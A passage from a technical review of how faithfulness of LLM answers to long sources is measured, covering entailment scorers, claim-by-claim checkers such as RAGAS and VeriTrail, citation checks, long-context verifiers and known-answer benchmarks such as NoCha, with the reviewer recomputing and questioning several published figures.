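Ramprasad and Wallace also raised scores by adding fixed phrases with no content. For entailment-based and other trained scorers, the increase was often larger than the difference between a less faithful summarising model and a more faithful one. A developer who chose a model by such a score could therefore end up with one that pads its answers.

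The GPT-4o-mini prompt was the most robust, but it relied partly on what the model already knew. When given Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, it scored the true but unsupported claim above the false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported claim in 0.2% of cases. Such errors were rare, and the test used well-known facts, but they are most likely to matter for sources such as fiction and outdated documents.

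### Clinical-trial summaries

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) checked an entailment classifier against human scores for summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries for doctors, patients and insurers. A small classifier scored each summary sentence, using the trial record as the premise. One annotator graded 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

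The average entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the overall human score (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims, the most common problem, the correlation was −0.058. With 51 summaries, the interval for that correlation is about −0.33 to 0.22, so the classifier could still be weakly able to detect unsupported claims.

Williams argues that a plausible addition gets a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record, but a classifier that worked properly would label the addition neutral and give it a low entailment score. The more likely problem is that the classifier gave low scores to almost everything. The average was between 0.16 and 0.25 for all three models, which leaves little room to distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones. The records combine several structured fields, including tables of outcomes, and are very different from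 the short premises such classifiers are usually trained on.

Unless Williams reversed one of the scales, summaries with higher contradiction scores also received better human grades for balanced reporting, when worse grades would be expected. Williams calls the classifier a screening tool and not a calibrated measure, but also uses it to conclude that adding research abstracts to the prompt makes summaries more faithful. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, and no annotator checked whether the new summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

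## Checking each claim against evidence, and verifiers trained on long inputs

Developers have tried to fix these scorers in two ways. One is to split the answer into claims, find evidence for each, and judge each claim separately. The other is to train a verifier on long inputs so that it can judge an answer against a long source in one pass.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A language model usually does the splitting. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model decide whether a sentence contains anything checkable, rewrite it so that it makes sense alone, list the relationships it asserts, and write out the claims. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Sadly, he left because it had lost money for three years". The model drops "sadly" and restores the names to get "Tom Reyes left Harlow Foods because Harlow Foods had lost money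 for three years". This yields three claims: Reyes left, the company lost money for three years, and the losses were the reason he left. If the model skipped the relationships, the third claim would be left out and never checked. Relationships between sentences are harder to keep, which is why claim splitting fails to catch the reordered stories in MontageLie.

Some sentences shouldn't be counted as claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can lower a score unfairly. RAGAS made a similar mistake in Mohammadi's test when it marked "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

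Mistakes in splitting answers into claims may have little effect on scores. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 answer segments. Eleven had problems: five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a pronoun or similar reference unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the faulty splits changed those segments' scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. The error rate could be higher for answers about a novel with many characters.

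Errors are rarer among the parts of claims than among whole claims, because a single false part makes the whole claim false. In the real-world claims behind *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), 20.3% of the whole claims were false, but only 8.3% of their parts were. When a checker works on parts, a larger share of its flags will therefore be false alarms. The paper also found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference or do harm.

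The checker can then search the source for passages about each claim, or read the whole source for every claim. For 20 claims about a 100,000-token book, retrieving fifteen 500-token passages per claim cuts the reading from 2 million tokens to 150,000, but the search may miss the evidence.

### Two formulas for the same answer

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a widely used version of this procedure. An LLM turns the answer into statements. It then receives the retrieved context with all the statements, and gives a short explanation and a yes or no for each. The score is

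faithfulness = supported statements / all statements.

LiveRAG, a 2025 contest in which teams answered 500 questions from a collection of 15 million web documents, used a variant that Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) describe in *SIGIR 2025*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each claim with each retrieved passage separately. It returned 1 if the passage entailed the claim, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the claim. Each claim keeps its best passage score, and the answer gets the mean:

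faithfulness = (1/n) Σ꜀ maxᵣ NLI(c, r), where n is the number of claims, c is a claim and r is a passage.

Suppose a system retrieves three passages about a library:

- A: "The library, which opened in 1931, closed for repairs in 2019."
- B: "A fire in 2018 destroyed the map room of the library, which opened in 1931."
- C: "The library, which opened in 1931, reopened in 2022 after repairs costing £3 million."

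The answer makes five claims:

| Claim | A | B | C | RAGAS verdict | LiveRAG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library closed in 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| A fire destroyed its map room | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| It stayed closed for about three years | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| The repairs cost £2 million | 0 | 0 | −1 | No | 0 |
| It opened in 1921 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No | −1 |

If every verdict is correct, RAGAS gives 3/5 = 0.6 and LiveRAG gives (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/5 = 0.2. LiveRAG's scale runs from −1 to 1, but the methods also treat some claims differently. The claim of a three-year closure needs passages A and C together, so only RAGAS can accept it. The wrong repair cost contradicts passage C, but its best LiveRAG score is 0 because the other passages don't mention the cost. LiveRAG gives a claim −1 only if every passage contradicts it.

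This makes some of the contest results puzzling. Two teams averaged −0.91 and −0.99, which under the published formula would mean that almost every claim contradicted every passage the team had supplied. Carmel and colleagues explain that one team with a negative score had drastically shortened its passages, but a very short passage should usually be neutral toward a claim. The scoring program may have given −1 to claims that merely lacked support, or to answers without usable passages.

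To save money, the evaluation also gave the judge only the first 300 words of each answer and the first ten passages, although one team had used 50. A fabricated claim after the 300th word therefore didn't lower a team's score, while a claim that relied on the eleventh passage looked unsupported.

Tools differ in how they calculate "faithfulness". *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) ran RAGAS on one document at a time because of context limits, so its version can't accept a claim that needs two documents. DeepEval, another tool, counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers based on retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 by this measure, while answers written with no source scored 0.978. The paper correctly calls the higher figure an artefact. It recommends reading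 faithfulness alongside a relevance score, but that isn't enough, because an invented answer can still be relevant.

The original evidence for RAGAS comes from an easy test. Es and colleagues used 50 questions about Wikipedia pages on recent events. For each question, the task was to pick the more faithful of two ChatGPT answers, one written with the page's introduction and one without it. RAGAS matched the annotators' choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% for a direct grade from 0 to 10 with ties broken at random. The events were too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data, so the answers written without the introduction were probably full of unsupported guesses. The introductions were also short, so the test didn't measure how well RAGAS works on long sources.

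A newer study, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026), found much less agreement between judges on single answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples with the same instructions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35. In another test, replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the scores but not the ranking of four system designs. RAGAS scores may therefore be good enough to compare designs, but a pass mark chosen with one judge can't be used with another.

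### When every segment has to pass

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported segments, and its errors are independent. If an answer passes only when every segment passes, a faithful 20-segment answer passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To pass 95% of faithful answers of this length, the checker could wrongly flag only 0.26% of supported segments, or one in 390.

Averaging avoids these failures but hides single errors. A faithful answer then scores 0.95 on average. If the checker catches 80% of unsupported segments, an answer with one such segment scores about 0.91 on average. The difference is smaller than the chance variation between faithful answers, which has a standard deviation of about 0.05. A pass mark on the mean is the same as a limit on the number of flags:

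| Rule for a 20-segment answer | Faithful answers that pass | Answers with one unsupported segment that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every segment must pass | 36% | 92% |
| Mean of at least 0.95 (one flag allowed) | 74% | 55% |
| Mean of at least 0.90 (two flags allowed) | 92% | 21% |

None of these rules is good at both tasks, and only a more accurate checker would fix that. If the false alarms clustered in a few answers, a larger share of the faithful answers would pass the strictest rule, up to 95%. Averaging works better for comparing two systems over thousands of segments, because the random errors largely cancel out.

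### Questions in both directions

Some scorers turn claims into questions. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions to measure both coverage and consistency. For coverage, an LLM writes 6 to 12 questions from the source, and the score is the share that can be answered from the summary. For consistency, the LLM writes 4 to 10 questions with answers from the summary, answers the same questions from the source, and compares the two sets of answers. Only the consistency score is relevant to faithfulness, since coverage measures completeness.

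Each pair of answers gets a similarity score between 0 and 1. The consistency score is the mean of these, with any similarity of 0.6 or less counted as zero. If four pairs have similarities of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

One of the similarity measures counts shared words, so it can miss a contradiction. "The supplier may end the contract" and "The supplier may not end the contract" share six words, so their similarity is 2 × 6/(6 + 7) = 0.92.

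A few questions also leave much of a long summary unchecked. If one of 20 claims is false and ten questions each test a different claim chosen at random, the questions miss the false claim half the time. The method does help with revision, though, because each failed question shows what the summary got wrong and what the source has instead.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on seven datasets. With the larger of their two LLMs, Kendall's tau for consistency ranged from 0.18 to 0.49 on scientific papers, depending on the similarity measure. On government reports it ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, with none of the values statistically significant. These correlations appear to compare rankings of the 12 systems that wrote the summaries, rather than rankings of individual summaries. On the government reports, the scorer therefore ordered only 52% to 64% of pairs of systems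 the same way people did.

The government reports used as sources also probably average about 4,500 words, rather than the 27,631 the paper gives. That figure is almost certainly a count of characters, since the same table lists 105 "words" for one-sentence news summaries.

A model also revised summaries using the failed questions. Among summaries with low consistency scores, the average score rose by between 28% and 47%, depending on the dataset. The same metric was used to select the summaries, guide the revisions and measure the result, so part of the rise may come from chance or from better answers to those particular questions.

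### Citations checked one by one

A system can also cite its own evidence, which a checker then compares with each sentence. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models this way in *L-CiteEval*, using 2,080 questions and summarization requests with sources of up to 48,000 tokens. They divided each source into numbered chunks, usually of 128 or 256 tokens, and told the models to put chunk numbers after each statement. An entailment classifier built for long inputs then checked each statement against the chunks it cited.

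*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited chunks, taken together, entail. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful. A citation counts as useful if the cited chunks together entail the sentence, and either that chunk entails it alone or the others don't entail it without that chunk. Take an answer with four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited chunks | What they support | Sentence supported | Useful citations |
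|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Chunk 3 is enough | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 9 | The sentence needs both | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 4 and 7 | Chunk 4 is enough, and 7 is irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | None | – | No | – |

Recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and precision is 4/5 = 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.77. Sentence 2 gets credit because the classifier reads both chunks at once, so the method can accept claims that combine passages. Sentence 4 counts as unsupported even if it just says "I hope this helps". *LongCite* (2024) gives full recall to sentences that need no citation, and it allows half credit. It also tracks citation length, because a model could otherwise score well by citing the entire source every time.

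Making the source longer can make a model's citations worse without changing its answers much. Tang and colleagues added unrelated text to the sources for a fixed set of questions about stories. Between the shortest sources (up to 8,000 tokens) and the longest (16,000 to 32,000), GPT-4o's citation F1 fell from 62 to 33, while its answer recall stayed between 61 and 65. They describe GPT-4o as relatively stable, which was true on most of the other tasks but not on this one. The classifier reads only the cited chunks, so the extra text could not have affected it directly.

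They also conclude that models with poor citations tend to answer from memory instead of from the source, but the scores don't establish that. On questions about a single document, Mistral NeMo averaged only 0.68 citations per answer, so many of its answers had none. It may have used the source and ignored the instruction to cite it.

Citation checking also has the opposite weakness, because it never examines text that the answer doesn't cite, such as a later amendment that cancels the cited clause.

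### Tracing a claim back through a pipeline

Many systems produce an answer in stages, for example by summarizing each chapter of a book and then summarizing the summaries. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses these intermediate texts to trace claims back to the source. An LLM first checks a claim against the texts that the model used to write the final answer. It selects numbered sentences as evidence, and the program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the LLM can't invent a quotation. After the LLM gives a verdict, VeriTrail moves back a stage and repeats the check on the inputs that the model used to write the texts that supplied evidence.

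A claim passes if the evidence still supports it when the checker reaches the original source. If a claim fails at one stage, the checker goes back through the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case it missed something. It stops after q failures in a row. If a chapter summary supports a claim but the chapter itself doesn't, the error probably arose when the model summarized the chapter, so the developer knows which step to fix.

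This helps with claims that combine passages, because an intermediate summary may bring together facts that are hundreds of pages apart. The checker can start from the summary and look for each fact in the pages it summarizes.

The researchers tested VeriTrail on 734 human-labelled claims from summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens, and on 560 from answers about 1,479 news articles totalling 1.19 million tokens. VeriTrail and the retrieval method both used GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of faithful claims each method passed, the percentage of unfaithful claims it caught, and its balanced accuracy.

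| Method | Books: passed | Books: caught | Books: balanced accuracy | News: passed | News: caught | News: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 83.0 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 96.4 | 70.8 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 55.9 | 76.3 |
| 15 retrieved chunks | 83.3 | 69.8 | 76.5 | 90.5 | 57.5 | 74.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 77.7 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 95.4 | 43.3 | 69.4 |
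| AlignScore | 73.6 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 90.3 | 31.2 | 60.8 | 45.1 | 70.1 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 98.7 | 17.7 | 58.2 | 93.8 | 29.1 | 61.5 |

VeriTrail's lead is more convincing because the researchers gave retrieval, MiniCheck and AlignScore the settings that worked best on these same claims. On books, VeriTrail with q = 1 raises about as many false alarms as retrieval but catches many more errors. With q = 3, it catches about as many errors as retrieval with far fewer false alarms. The percentages are consistent with a total of 96 unfaithful book claims, of which VeriTrail with q = 3 caught 68 and retrieval caught 67.

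These results don't show whether retrieval is better than reading the whole source, because the two methods used different models. GPT-4.1 Mini also received only about 80% of the news articles, because the rest didn't fit. FABLES used GPT-4 Turbo for both methods, and it did better with the whole book than with five retrieved passages.

The choice of q matters most when an answer has many claims. If errors on book claims were independent, all 20 claims in a faithful answer would pass 48% of the time with q = 3, but only 2% with q = 1. However, a higher q makes false claims more likely to appear supported. On news, raising q from 1 to 3 cut the share of unfaithful claims caught from 90% to 56%.

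VeriTrail needs a pipeline that saves every intermediate text, and one pipeline in the study produced more than 100,000 of them. For an answer written in one step, it can search only the source. Metropolitansky and Larson describe the method as cost-effective. Like other claim-by-claim methods, it can miss errors in the order of events.

### An encoder that combines chunks

A verifier can learn to combine chunks before it reaches a verdict, instead of judging each one separately. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, built such a verifier from RoBERTa, the small model behind AlignScore. It divides the source into up to 32 chunks of 256 tokens and the answer into up to eight. RoBERTa turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and an extra layer learns which chunks matter and how they relate. The model then returns a single verdict on the whole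 answer.

The design saves a lot of computation. Comparing every token with every other in a 10,240-token input takes about 105 million comparisons. Comparing tokens only within each of 40 chunks takes about 2.6 million, and comparing the chunks with one another adds fewer than 2,000. But the model has to compress each chunk into one list of numbers, so a detail such as a date may be lost before the model compares the source with the answer.

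The test used book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and expert-written summaries averaging 505. GPT-4o introduced errors into about half of the summaries, either by adding an invented sentence or by rewriting a sentence to contradict the original.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, trained on the same data | 47.9 | 87.5 | – | 18.2 |
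| AlignScore | 50.1 | 60.0 | – | 1.4 |
| RefChecker (claim by claim, GPT-4o-mini) | 52.1 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole chapter | 53.1 | 78.7 | 57.4 | 0.8 |
| New encoder | 54.5 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 18.6 |

The new encoder's reported balanced accuracy doesn't match its precision and recall. If "faithful" is the positive label, balanced accuracies calculated from precision and recall almost exactly match the reported values for RefChecker and GPT-4o-mini. The same calculation gives the new encoder 58.4 instead of the reported 67.2, so its lead over GPT-4o-mini may be one point rather than ten. Both LLM baselines used a small 2024 model, so the experiment shows little about current judges.

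The encoder has a clearer advantage in speed. It checked about 20 times as many summaries per second as GPT-4o-mini, although the encoder ran on eight A100 GPUs and GPT-4o-mini was accessed over a network. Training it required only 1,000 examples, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it needs new training data for each domain.

### An encoder with a 32,000-token window

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended an encoder's window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens so that the source, question and answer fit in one input. Enlarging the window alone made the encoder ignore distant text. They therefore hid words in the second half of long documents that also appeared in the first half, so the encoder had to look far back to recover them. They also penalized large changes to weights that had mattered in the original training. Finally, they trained the encoder to mark each token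 of an answer as supported or unsupported, which lets it show where an error is.

The long-document test has 337 items averaging 17,500 tokens. An LLM wrote answers about stories, articles and government reports, and the researchers prompted a model to insert errors into half of the answers. The new encoder found 55% of the errors, with an F1 of 0.50. The 8,000-token encoder, which truncated 95% of the inputs, found 6%, with an F1 of 0.10.

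The researchers attribute the low recall to evidence that fell outside the shorter window, but missing evidence should make a checker flag more statements, not fewer. The answer comes last in the input, so truncation may have removed the answer itself. In that case, the comparison mostly shows that a checker can't find errors in text it never received. The researchers made no comparison with an LLM judge or with a checker that scores every chunk.

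The new encoder had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50, which imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were wrong. It's unclear whether these figures were calculated over tokens or whole answers. If over answers, flagging every answer would have scored an F1 of 0.67, because half of them contained errors.

The encoder also can't use its whole context window reliably. In a separate test, it could dependably copy a word from up to about 2,000 tokens earlier in the text, but it struggled beyond 4,000. It may therefore have found some errors from the answer's wording, without using the relevant part of the source.

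The longer window slightly reduced accuracy on short documents. On RAGTruth, a human-labeled dataset with sources of at most 2,632 tokens, the encoder had an F1 of 77.0% for whole answers, compared with 79.2% for an existing 8,000-token detector. The gap was larger for individual tokens, where the encoder scored 0.53 and the detector scored 0.62.

The encoder takes 32 milliseconds to process a 16,000-token input and 63 milliseconds for 24,000 tokens. Stopping at layer 16 of 22 cut these times to 24 and 47 milliseconds and kept 97% of the F1 on validation data. At these speeds, a developer can check every answer before a user sees it, which would be expensive with a large LLM judge.

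### Reward models for long contexts

A *reward model* ranks answers so that developers can train another model to prefer the better ones. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models to judge answers to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. To make training examples, they selected the relevant passages, had a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone, and then put the rest of the source back. They then trained each reward model to give explanations that matched its verdicts. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took less than 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

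They also built Long-RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses or ranks up to four. Subramanian's 243 pairs appear to come from it. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 43.7 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 43.9 |
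| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9 | – |
| Random choice | 37.5 | – |

The paper emphasizes that the small models matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini scored only 3.4 points above random choice. Before training, all four small models scored below random choice, at least partly because they often failed to reply in the required format. Some of their gain therefore comes from learning to give a valid answer.

The benchmark also measures faithfulness only indirectly, because its labels come from automatic metrics such as word overlap with a reference summary. The four trained models scored between 50% and 56% on pairs that test citations, the task closest to faithfulness, where guessing scores 50%. A ranking doesn't show whether the better response is faithful, so a developer still needs another check before showing that response to a user.

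### Injected errors and real ones

Researchers insert errors because this gives them thousands of labelled examples without paying people to read long sources. The labels are useful only if finding an inserted error takes the same skill as finding a real one. The printed examples from Liu, Halder and colleagues suggest it often doesn't. In a summary of Machiavelli, GPT-4o changed a sentence to describe mercenaries as "essential", but the next sentence still describes them as unreliable. A checker could find this error without reading the source, because the summary contradicts itself.

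The other printed example adds a sentence about well-designed cities with "strategically placed fortifications and supply depots". The summary already mentions walls, moats and public warehouses, so the addition is arguably not an error. The added sentence also reads like polished AI prose in a text written by a person, so a detector might learn to recognise the style.

The researchers didn't check the examples by hand. They measured how predictable the summaries were to a small language model, and took a slight rise in predictability after the edits as a sign of quality. The rise shows that the edited text was fluent, but not that the labels were right. Greater predictability could also reveal which summaries had been edited.

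Real errors are often less obvious, like the slight exaggerations in Mohammadi's test and the claims in FABLES that took indirect reasoning to disprove. In *LongNovel*, training on planted errors raised Qwen3-8B's score, while training on natural errors alone hardly helped.

The proportion of errors in the data also matters. Liu, He and colleagues found that adding question-answering data in which 89% to 100% of the answers contained errors made their detector flag errors too often.

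Researchers can test for these shortcuts by running a detector on the answers with the source removed or replaced by an unrelated one. If the detector still finds most of the inserted errors, it isn't checking them against the source. Researchers can then measure how well it finds errors that models make on their own by testing it on human-labelled claims about whole books, like those in the VeriTrail test.

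## Tests whose correct answer is known in advance

Scoring an answer to a long source is hard mostly because nobody knows the right verdict until someone has read the source. A researcher who writes the source, or the claims about it, can settle the verdict beforehand. Suppose someone invents a company called Delmar Freight, states its 2019 revenue of $41 million in one of a hundred documents, and asks a model for the figure. A program can mark the reply by looking for "41 million". The researcher can also ask for the 2018 revenue, which no document gives, and count any figure in the reply as fabricated. Marking takes no longer for a thousand documents than for one. (The planted errors in *LongNovel* apply the same idea to judges.)

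### Facts that exist before the documents

*Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the documents. For a theme such as three students preparing for an exam, a model made up subtopics and then several specific *insights* for each, such as that one student uses a meditation app for 15 minutes every morning. It then wrote about 100 documents, each with a random selection of insights, and every insight appeared in at least five documents. The collections averaged 93,000 tokens each. The models under test had to answer a question about one subtopic with a bulleted list and cite the documents that supported each point.

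The scoring gives each insight 100 points for full coverage in the answer, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none. It then compares the cited documents with the list of documents known to contain the insight. One of the printed examples works out like this:

| Insight | Coverage | Citations that are correct | Correct documents cited | Citation F1 | Coverage × F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-minute study blocks | 100 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 29 | 29 |
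| Meditation app | 50 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 73 | 36 |
| Breathing exercises | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The joint score is the mean of the last column, about 22. Scoring citations needs no judge, but GPT-4o scores coverage. Its coverage scores correlated at 0.72 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.77 between annotators, and using it cost $7 for 200 summaries instead of $325. GPT-4o's task here is also much easier than checking faithfulness, because it compares a short answer with a short list of insights and never reads the documents.

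The joint score barely measures faithfulness, though. The answer in the example had another bullet, about keeping a structured schedule, which matched no insight and did not lower the score. An invented bullet would not have lowered it either, although it would have used up one of the bullets the prompt allowed.

Two people who wrote ten answers using only the relevant documents averaged 56.1. The best model in that setting, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 44.6. The people scored higher because their citations were better (73.9 against 64.1), though three of the models beat them on coverage. When GPT-4o was given the whole collection, its coverage fell only from 76.6 to 66.1, but its citation score fell from 54.6 to 16.2. These models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

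### 172 billion tokens without a judge

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used no judge. A program fills a database with invented entities and facts, then uses templates to turn it into readable documents, so no language model helps write them. The same database supplies the questions and the correct answers. Some questions need one document, and others need counting, adding or comparing across several. A third group asks about an entity or detail that isn't in the documents, and any specific answer to these is a *fabrication*.

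Roig tested 35 open-weight models, with eight runs at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is). The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature, in percent, for a selection of the models.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.4 | 12.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | – |
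| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 56.7 | – |

Up to 128,000 tokens, the choice of model affects fabrication far more than the length of the input does. The near-tripling that Roig emphasises between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens is the best model's rise from 1.2% to 3.2%. Across the 26 models tested at both lengths, the median change was a rise of about 4 percentage points, and seven models fabricated less at the greater length. Some models fabricate much more at 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.6 worsens the most. Roig's finding that every model exceeds 10% at that length is weaker than it sounds, because Roig couldn't test four of the five models that were below 10%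 at 128,000 tokens, as they don't support the longer input.

These rates apply only to trap questions, not to all answers. At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about 26% of the trap questions. If one in 20 questions from real users asked for something the documents lack, and the model fabricated answers to those at the same rate, they would make up about 1.3% of all its replies.

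A model could also get a fabrication rate of 0% by replying "not in the documents" to everything, so the rate should be reported with accuracy on questions that do have an answer. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but one fabricated fifteen times as often as the other, a difference that a test without trap questions would have missed.

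Accuracy fell most with context length on questions that combine documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of them correctly at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000. At the longer length, it still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly. Roig reports these errors separately from hallucination because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic.

The study covers no closed models. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested three, along with DeepSeek V3.2, by planting invented facts about characters in Balzac's novels. GPT-5-mini, apparently also one of the four models tested, graded the replies against an answer key, which leaves less room for self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided fabrication 86.5% of the time on average and 86% at a million tokens, so length made almost no difference to its score.

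They also added an instruction to admit when the text doesn't contain the answer. ChatGPT-5-mini's score for avoiding fabrication rose from 74% to 90%. But at its limit of 272,000 tokens, the share of planted facts it reported correctly fell from 89% to 72%, because it declined to answer questions whose answers were in the text. The instruction had almost no effect on fabrication by Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

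### One true claim and one false

Another way to know the correct answer in advance is to have people who have read a book write claims about it. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, collected 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, which average 127,000 tokens and were nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair contains two slightly different claims about the same event, only one of which is true. In the example on the website of the benchmark, NoCha, the claims differ on whether a character can work out which portal a key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really the cure for a poison. The model receives the whole novel and one claim at a time, and must answer true or false.

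A model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. A model that always answered "true" would score 50% if each claim were marked separately, but it scores 0 when claims are marked in pairs. More generally, a model that answers "true" with probability q, whatever the claim, gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q). This reaches its maximum of 25% at q = 0.5, so a model cannot score above 25% by being lenient or strict without some knowledge of which claim is true.

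NoCha is also a direct test of LLM judges, since checking one claim against a whole book is exactly what a faithfulness judge does. The balanced accuracies here follow from the published counts:

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 0.77 | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 0.73 | 49.4% |
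| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 0.72 | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 0.69 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o, 50 retrieved passages | 65.7% | 79.6% | 0.73 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o, 5 retrieved passages | 33.7% | 90.0% | 0.62 | 28.2% |

GPT-4o's pair score of 56% is better than it looks, because its balanced accuracy is 0.77, similar to what good judges reached in *LongNovel*. If its two verdicts on a pair were independent, it would get 59% of pairs right (0.775 × 0.759). The actual score is a little lower, probably because a model with low confidence about an event tends to give both claims the same label.

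Not every model in the table is lenient. Claude 3 Opus accepted 35% of the false claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 45% of the true ones. With only five retrieved passages, GPT-4o rejected two-thirds of the true claims, as expected when the evidence is missing. The missing evidence also made it look excellent on false claims.

Adding irrelevant text can make models less accurate. On four collections of short stories, Karpinska and colleagues gave the models either the one story a claim was about or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on pairs was as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy changed little. Models also got 41.6% of pairs right when the claims required the whole book, compared with 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough, though the researchers labelled only 121 pairs this way.

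Pairs make lucky verdicts rarer but don't eliminate them. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for correct verdicts on novels the researchers knew, and found that 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 22% of GPT-4o's were wrong.

A second group of readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels on single claims. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree with both labels in about 95% of pairs, which is the fairer figure to compare with the models' scores. The highest NoCha score in the later literature is 67.4%, for OpenAI's o1-preview, which *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports as the leader in early 2025. Models have improved so much since then that this score is little evidence of how well today's judges perform.

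### Generating the pairs

CLIPPER generates claims for about $0.05 each, compared with about $1.70 for each claim that readers wrote for NoCha. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outlines each chapter of a novel, then writes true and false claims from the outlines, and GPT-4o checks the claims against the same outlines. GPT-4o also summarises the whole novel in a few paragraphs, which Claude uses as background for claims about a single chapter. The outlines are about a tenth as long as the novels, so the models can write and check claims without 90,000 tokens of text in their prompts.

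Pham and colleagues checked 66 of these claims by hand and found 83% free of errors, compared with 27% of 52 claims that Claude wrote straight from the novels. Most of the improvement came from fewer duplicates, fewer wrong chapter references and fewer claims that revealed where the evidence was. For a test with known answers, the most important error is an invalid claim, one whose label is wrong or whose pair doesn't work. Working back from the percentages gives six invalid claims in each sample, or 9% and 12%, so the outlines hardly reduced this error. If 9% of claims are invalid, they could make between 9% and 18% of the pairs unusable, depending on how often both claims in a pair are invalid.

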